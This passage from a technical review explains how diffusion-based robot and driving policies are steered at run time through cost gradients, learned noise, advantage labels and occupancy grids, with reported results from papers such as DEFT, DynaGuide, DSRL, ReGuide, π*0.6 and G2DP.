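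Users can then describe a task through the states alone. A joystick command gives the speed and direction of the body, not the movement of each motor. The joystick cost is the squared difference between the planned and requested velocities. Its gradient changes the planned states, and the actions adjust because the network denoises both together. To reach a waypoint $g$, the cost at each planned time step is

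$$(1-e^{-2d})\,\lVert p-g\rVert^2 + e^{-2d}\,\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $p$ is the planned position, $v$ the planned velocity and $d$ the distance to the waypoint. If $d$ is in metres, 98 per cent of the weight at a distance of 2 metres is on getting closer. At 10 centimetres, 82 per cent is on slowing down. A third cost penalises body parts that come too close to an obstacle.

The real robot followed a joystick, walked to waypoints and avoided obstacles, but Liao and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations. They did count successes when they compared two ways to represent the body, with 50 runs per test. When the model planned the positions of body parts, the robot survived every simulated 15-second walk with a random push each second, and it followed joystick commands in 80 per cent of runs. When the model planned joint angles, the robot survived 72 per cent of the walks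 and failed every joystick run. Small errors in joint angles add up along a limb, and Liao and colleagues suspect that guidance pushed an already fragile controller further from its training data.

The robot also failed when its estimate of its own position drifted, and the model could get stuck in one skill if the requested skill was too different. After a fall, the robot mostly lay still, so people could safely lift it back up. The set-up depended on external motion-capture cameras and a separate computer, so the demonstrations don't show that the robot could work with only its own sensors.

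### An arm with damaged joints

Steering can also account for a change in the robot itself. *Moving On, Even When You're Broken* (Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFT, a planner for a seven-jointed Franka arm with joints that may be stuck, slow or limited in range. For each joint, the network receives the lowest and highest angles and velocities the joint can still reach. Another input specifies whether the hand may move freely or must keep its orientation and move in a straight line, as when it pushes a drawer.

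DEFT's training data pairs ordinary planned movements with invented joint limits just wide enough to allow each one, so no broken arms were needed. During generation, DEFT overwrites the start and goal and clamps every planned angle and velocity to the current limits.

In simulations of about 4,700 combinations of joint failures, DEFT succeeded in 99.6 per cent of free movements, compared with 42.4 per cent for a classical search method. DEFT succeeded in 46.4 per cent of straight-line movements, compared with 30.9 per cent for a classical optimiser, although some of those problems may have had no solution. Removing the network's inputs changed the share of simulated plans that obeyed their constraints by only one or two percentage points, probably because the clamp already enforces the joint limits.

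The hardware tests used an undamaged arm with artificial limits, and the planner knew them. In the drawer task, the arm had to open a drawer, push an object to where the arm could grasp it, put the object inside and close the drawer. In the erasing task, the arm earned partial credit for picking up an eraser, removing some text and keeping hold of the eraser. Each method had ten runs per task.

| Method | Drawer: successful runs | Erasing: average score out of 1 |
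|---|---|---|
| DEFT | 10 | 1.00 |
| DEFT without its inputs or fixed endpoints | 6 | 0.93 |
| Classical planner | 0 | 0.35 |

The reduced version of DEFT dropped objects and sometimes failed to open the drawer. It lacked both the inputs and the fixed endpoints, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Over 20 runs in total, the full version succeeded 10 times and the reduced version 6 times. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9 per cent of the time. A robot whose arm really broke would also have to detect the damage, which Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues leave to future work.

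### Steering a fixed policy towards a chosen object

People often want to redirect a policy that somebody else has already trained. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, do this with a separate dynamics model, which takes the current camera image and a proposed run of actions and predicts a compressed version $\hat z$ of a later image. The user supplies example images of wanted outcomes, compressed to $z_i^+$, and unwanted ones, $z_j^-$. The sampler then follows the gradient of

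$$\log\sum_i e^{-\lVert z_i^+-\hat z\rVert^2/\sigma} \;-\; \log\sum_j e^{-\lVert z_j^--\hat z\rVert^2/\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The nearest example dominates each sum. If one wanted image shows an open drawer and another a lit button, the policy can therefore pursue one of them instead of a meaningless compromise.

In the CALVIN simulator, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour 70 per cent of the time with drawers, switches and other fixed objects. A policy trained to take a goal image as input was nearly perfect on the same tasks. But when the goal images showed the right drawer or switch position with everything else in random places, that policy's success rate fell below 10 per cent, and DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often.

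Du and Song also removed 99 per cent of the demonstrations of one behaviour, turning on a switch, from the policy's training data. DynaGuide still produced the behaviour 40 per cent of the time, more often than using the same dynamics model to select among five samples. This fits the earlier point that selection works poorly for rare behaviour.

In one experiment, a real ARX5 arm ran a publicly available policy that puts a cup on a saucer, with and without steering, for 20 trials per policy. Given two cups at equal distances, the unsteered policy picks one at random. With steering, the arm placed the cup of the requested colour 72.5 per cent of the time. When the requested cup stood behind another, the steered arm grasped it in 80 per cent of trials, whereas the unsteered policy typically took the nearer one.

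Du and Song then steered the arm towards a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to handle. This doubled the number of times the arm reached for the mouse, although it still reached for the cup more often. They counted attempts because the policy could not pick the mouse up. The policy needed no retraining, but they collected 500 new demonstrations with two cups to train the dynamics model. In simulation, very strong guidance made the motion unstable, but repeating each denoising step several times reduced the instability.

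A person can also give the guidance directly. In Inference-Time Policy Steering, an earlier method, a user marks a point in space and the gradient pulls the robot's hand towards it. Du and Song found that this helped in CALVIN, though less than DynaGuide. The method also needs the object's exact position. They calculated the points from recordings, so their comparison doesn't measure how well people choose them. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes a method called DiSCo, which takes part of a movement from a human demonstration and fills in the rest by inpainting.

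*RoboPrompt* (2026) describes a system that turns occasional human input into a rough draft of the actions, which the policy then refines, starting from an adjustable denoising step. A noisier starting step gives the policy more freedom to change the draft but preserves less of what the person wanted.

### Practising with the starting noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) presents DSRL, a method in which a robot learns by trial and error which starting noise to use. Like Prior Guidance, DSRL uses a small network to choose the noise for the current state. But DSRL can learn from new trials as well as from recordings. In a new trial, the robot executes the actions generated from the chosen noise, and the small network learns from the reward.

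DSRL needs no access to the policy's weights or its intermediate denoising steps. This makes it practical for large models such as π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters. The table gives results on real Franka arms, where the only reward was for success.

| Policy and task | Practice episodes | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy: put a cube in a bowl | About 40 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
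| π0: turn on a toaster | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| π0: put a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first two improvements, but it could explain the third. A standard reinforcement learning method that did not use the diffusion policy failed all ten trials with the cube, even when a person corrected it during training. DSRL also improved a policy on three tasks with a cheaper WidowX arm after 100 to 150 practice episodes.

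The small network can choose only among actions the diffusion policy can generate. Wagenmaker and colleagues say the policy must already show some ability at the task. When they trained DSRL only on recordings for ten simulated OGBench tasks, its average success rate was 38 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the unsteered policy. FQL performed about as well as DSRL. DSRL never succeeded in the largest ant maze or on one of the puzzles.

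### Training on steered behaviour

Run-time guidance normally does not change the policy, so the policy keeps making the same mistakes. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on the successful steered runs. These runs show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes, which human demonstrations rarely show.

ReGuide divides a task into phases and gives each its own set of target states, because a state that is right for grasping may be wrong for placing. A dynamics model predicts where the proposed actions will lead. The sampler applies no guidance if the predicted state is already close to the current phase's targets, or if it is very far from them, because the dynamics model is unreliable there. On the Transport task, turning guidance off only for close predictions raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, and turning it off in both cases raised it by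 4.4.

Lin and colleagues tested ReGuide only in simulation, on four Robomimic tasks with few demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 2,500 runs, and the last column uses the best of their training procedures for each task.

| Task | Original policy | With guidance | After training on guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Square | 56.3% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Transport | 46.6% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
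| Tool Hang | 3.1% | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Guidance alone helped little, and its gain on the first task was smaller than the margin of error. Training on the guided runs helped far more. The extra data alone doesn't explain this, because training on the same number of successful unguided runs helped less. Each figure comes from one trained network, so how much results vary between training runs is unknown.

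### Large robot models

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies the same principle of learning from practice to a large vision-language-action model, using a procedure called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many time steps remain until success. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's text input during training. Human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot works by itself, the input includes "Advantage: positive".

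This is closely related to CFGRL's label for above-average actions, but Amin and colleagues mostly avoid high guidance weights, which they warn can push actions to the extremes of what the model can generate and make the robot aggressive. Instead, they raise or lower the advantage an action needs to be labelled positive. Suppose recorded actions follow a standard normal distribution and larger ones are better. The average positive action is 0.80 with a threshold of 0 and 1.53 with a threshold of 1. With the higher threshold, the positive examples are all still recorded actions, but there are fewer of them.

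The company tested the model on two-armed robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On espresso and the harder laundry task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are the company's own results, and they reflect the extra practice and human corrections as well as the advantage label. With the same robot data, though, Amin and colleagues found that the label worked significantly better than a conventional policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions with a high advantage.

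Other methods from 2026 also leave the large model unchanged. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) applies sample selection to π0. A vision-language model produces a visual trace of the intended movement once, at the start. The policy then proposes five action sequences at a time, and a geometric check that takes less than a millisecond picks the one that best fits the trace. The system is fast enough for a robot running at 15 steps per second. *PPGuide* (2026) follows the gradient of a learned performance predictor and needs no model of the robot's surroundings.

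*SteerAct* (2026) changes the strength of one feature inside the network. The same feature may need a different correction at different moments, so the system sets the timing and strength of each correction based on its recent history.

### Guided driving

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, which generates a car's path together with predicted paths for its neighbours. Gradients can steer the planner, without retraining it, towards a target speed, a smoother ride or a greater distance from other vehicles. On nuPlan, a benchmark that puts a planner in control of a simulated car in recorded traffic scenes, Diffusion Planner outperformed earlier learned planners on most tests. But the paper illustrates guidance with individual scenes, so it doesn't show how often guidance helps.

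Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *G2DP*, measured the effect over a whole benchmark. Several of them work for Mercedes-Benz, and all their driving tests were simulated. One network predicts the probability that each 25-centimetre square around the car will be occupied at each tenth of a second over the next 3 seconds. The system combines this probability $O$ with a cost $R$ for straying from the route:

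$$\psi = 0.95\,O + 0.05\,R.$$

At each planned moment, the car covers about 190 squares. The system averages the 15 highest costs among them, adds up these averages over the plan, and uses the gradient to steer the car's path toward a lower total. Averaging all the squares would understate a collision at one corner of the car, while using only the highest cost would make the planner react to a single wrong prediction.

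The next table compares three versions of the planner on nuPlan's hardest test set. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. All scores are out of 100.

| Guidance | Overall | Collision avoidance | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Distances to individual vehicles | 74.7 | 89.9 | 83.3 |
| Cost grid | 80.1 | 92.8 | 91.9 |

Distance-based guidance made driving worse overall, even though it used the other vehicles' true future paths. Yu and colleagues attribute this to abrupt late manoeuvres. The grid gives a smoother gradient, but without the route term it made the car brake too cautiously, and vehicles behind ran into the car more often.

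Yu and colleagues found that guidance worked best when applied only in the last two of the ten denoising steps. Starting earlier or using stronger guidance didn't help and often lowered the score. For Kaplan and Erkent's robot arm, however, guidance from the first step worked well. Their planner picked the best of 500 plans, so it could still find a good one if guidance spoiled some of them, whereas Yu and colleagues generate a single plan.

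Their abstract reports a gain of about 10 points in collision avoidance "over the unguided approach" on interPlan, a set of 335 difficult scenes. That comparison is with Diffusion Planner, a different network, so the gain can't all be attributed to guidance. The 3.6-point gain in the table above is better evidence, since only the guidance changed.

Simple rule-based planners remain competitive with diffusion planners in driving. On nuPlan's standard test set with vehicles that react, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.1 and the best version of G2DP scored 86.7. On the hardest set, G2DP scored 77.6 and PDM-Closed 75.2. Adding a rule-based correction after generation raised Diffusion Planner to 82.0 and G2DP to 81.7 on the hardest set, erasing G2DP's advantage. In 411 dense urban scenes recorded by drone, G2DP scored higher than Diffusion Planner for avoiding collisions (81.3 against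 70.3) but only 68.5 for staying on the drivable area.

### Simulated traffic

Engineers also steer the simulated traffic around a self-driving car, for example to test how the car copes with a speeding driver. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (2022) presents an early system, CTG. Its diffusion model is trained on real driving data, without any rules. The user then writes a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, and the sampler follows the gradient of a score for how well the planned path satisfies the rule. The survey *Diffusion Models for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2024) describes similar work on groups of vehicles and on pedestrians. The pedestrian system, TRACE, uses a physics-based controller to move each pedestrian along the generated path.

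The CTG paper notes that obeying a rule can conflict with realism. Suppose speeds on a street follow a bell curve with a mean of 13 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, and the user requests 20. If guidance penalises a speed $v$ by $\tfrac{k}{2}(v-20)^2$, the average simulated speed is

$$\frac{13/4 + 20k}{1/4 + k}.$$

This gives 16.5 at $k = 0.25$ and 18.6 at $k = 1$. Only about one real driver in 400 goes faster than 18.6, yet the simulated car is still slower than requested. The user asked for an unusual speed, so the speed alone isn't a fault. But if strong guidance also makes the simulated car turn corners in a way no driver would, testing a self-driving car against it reveals little about how the self-driving car would handle a real speeding driver.
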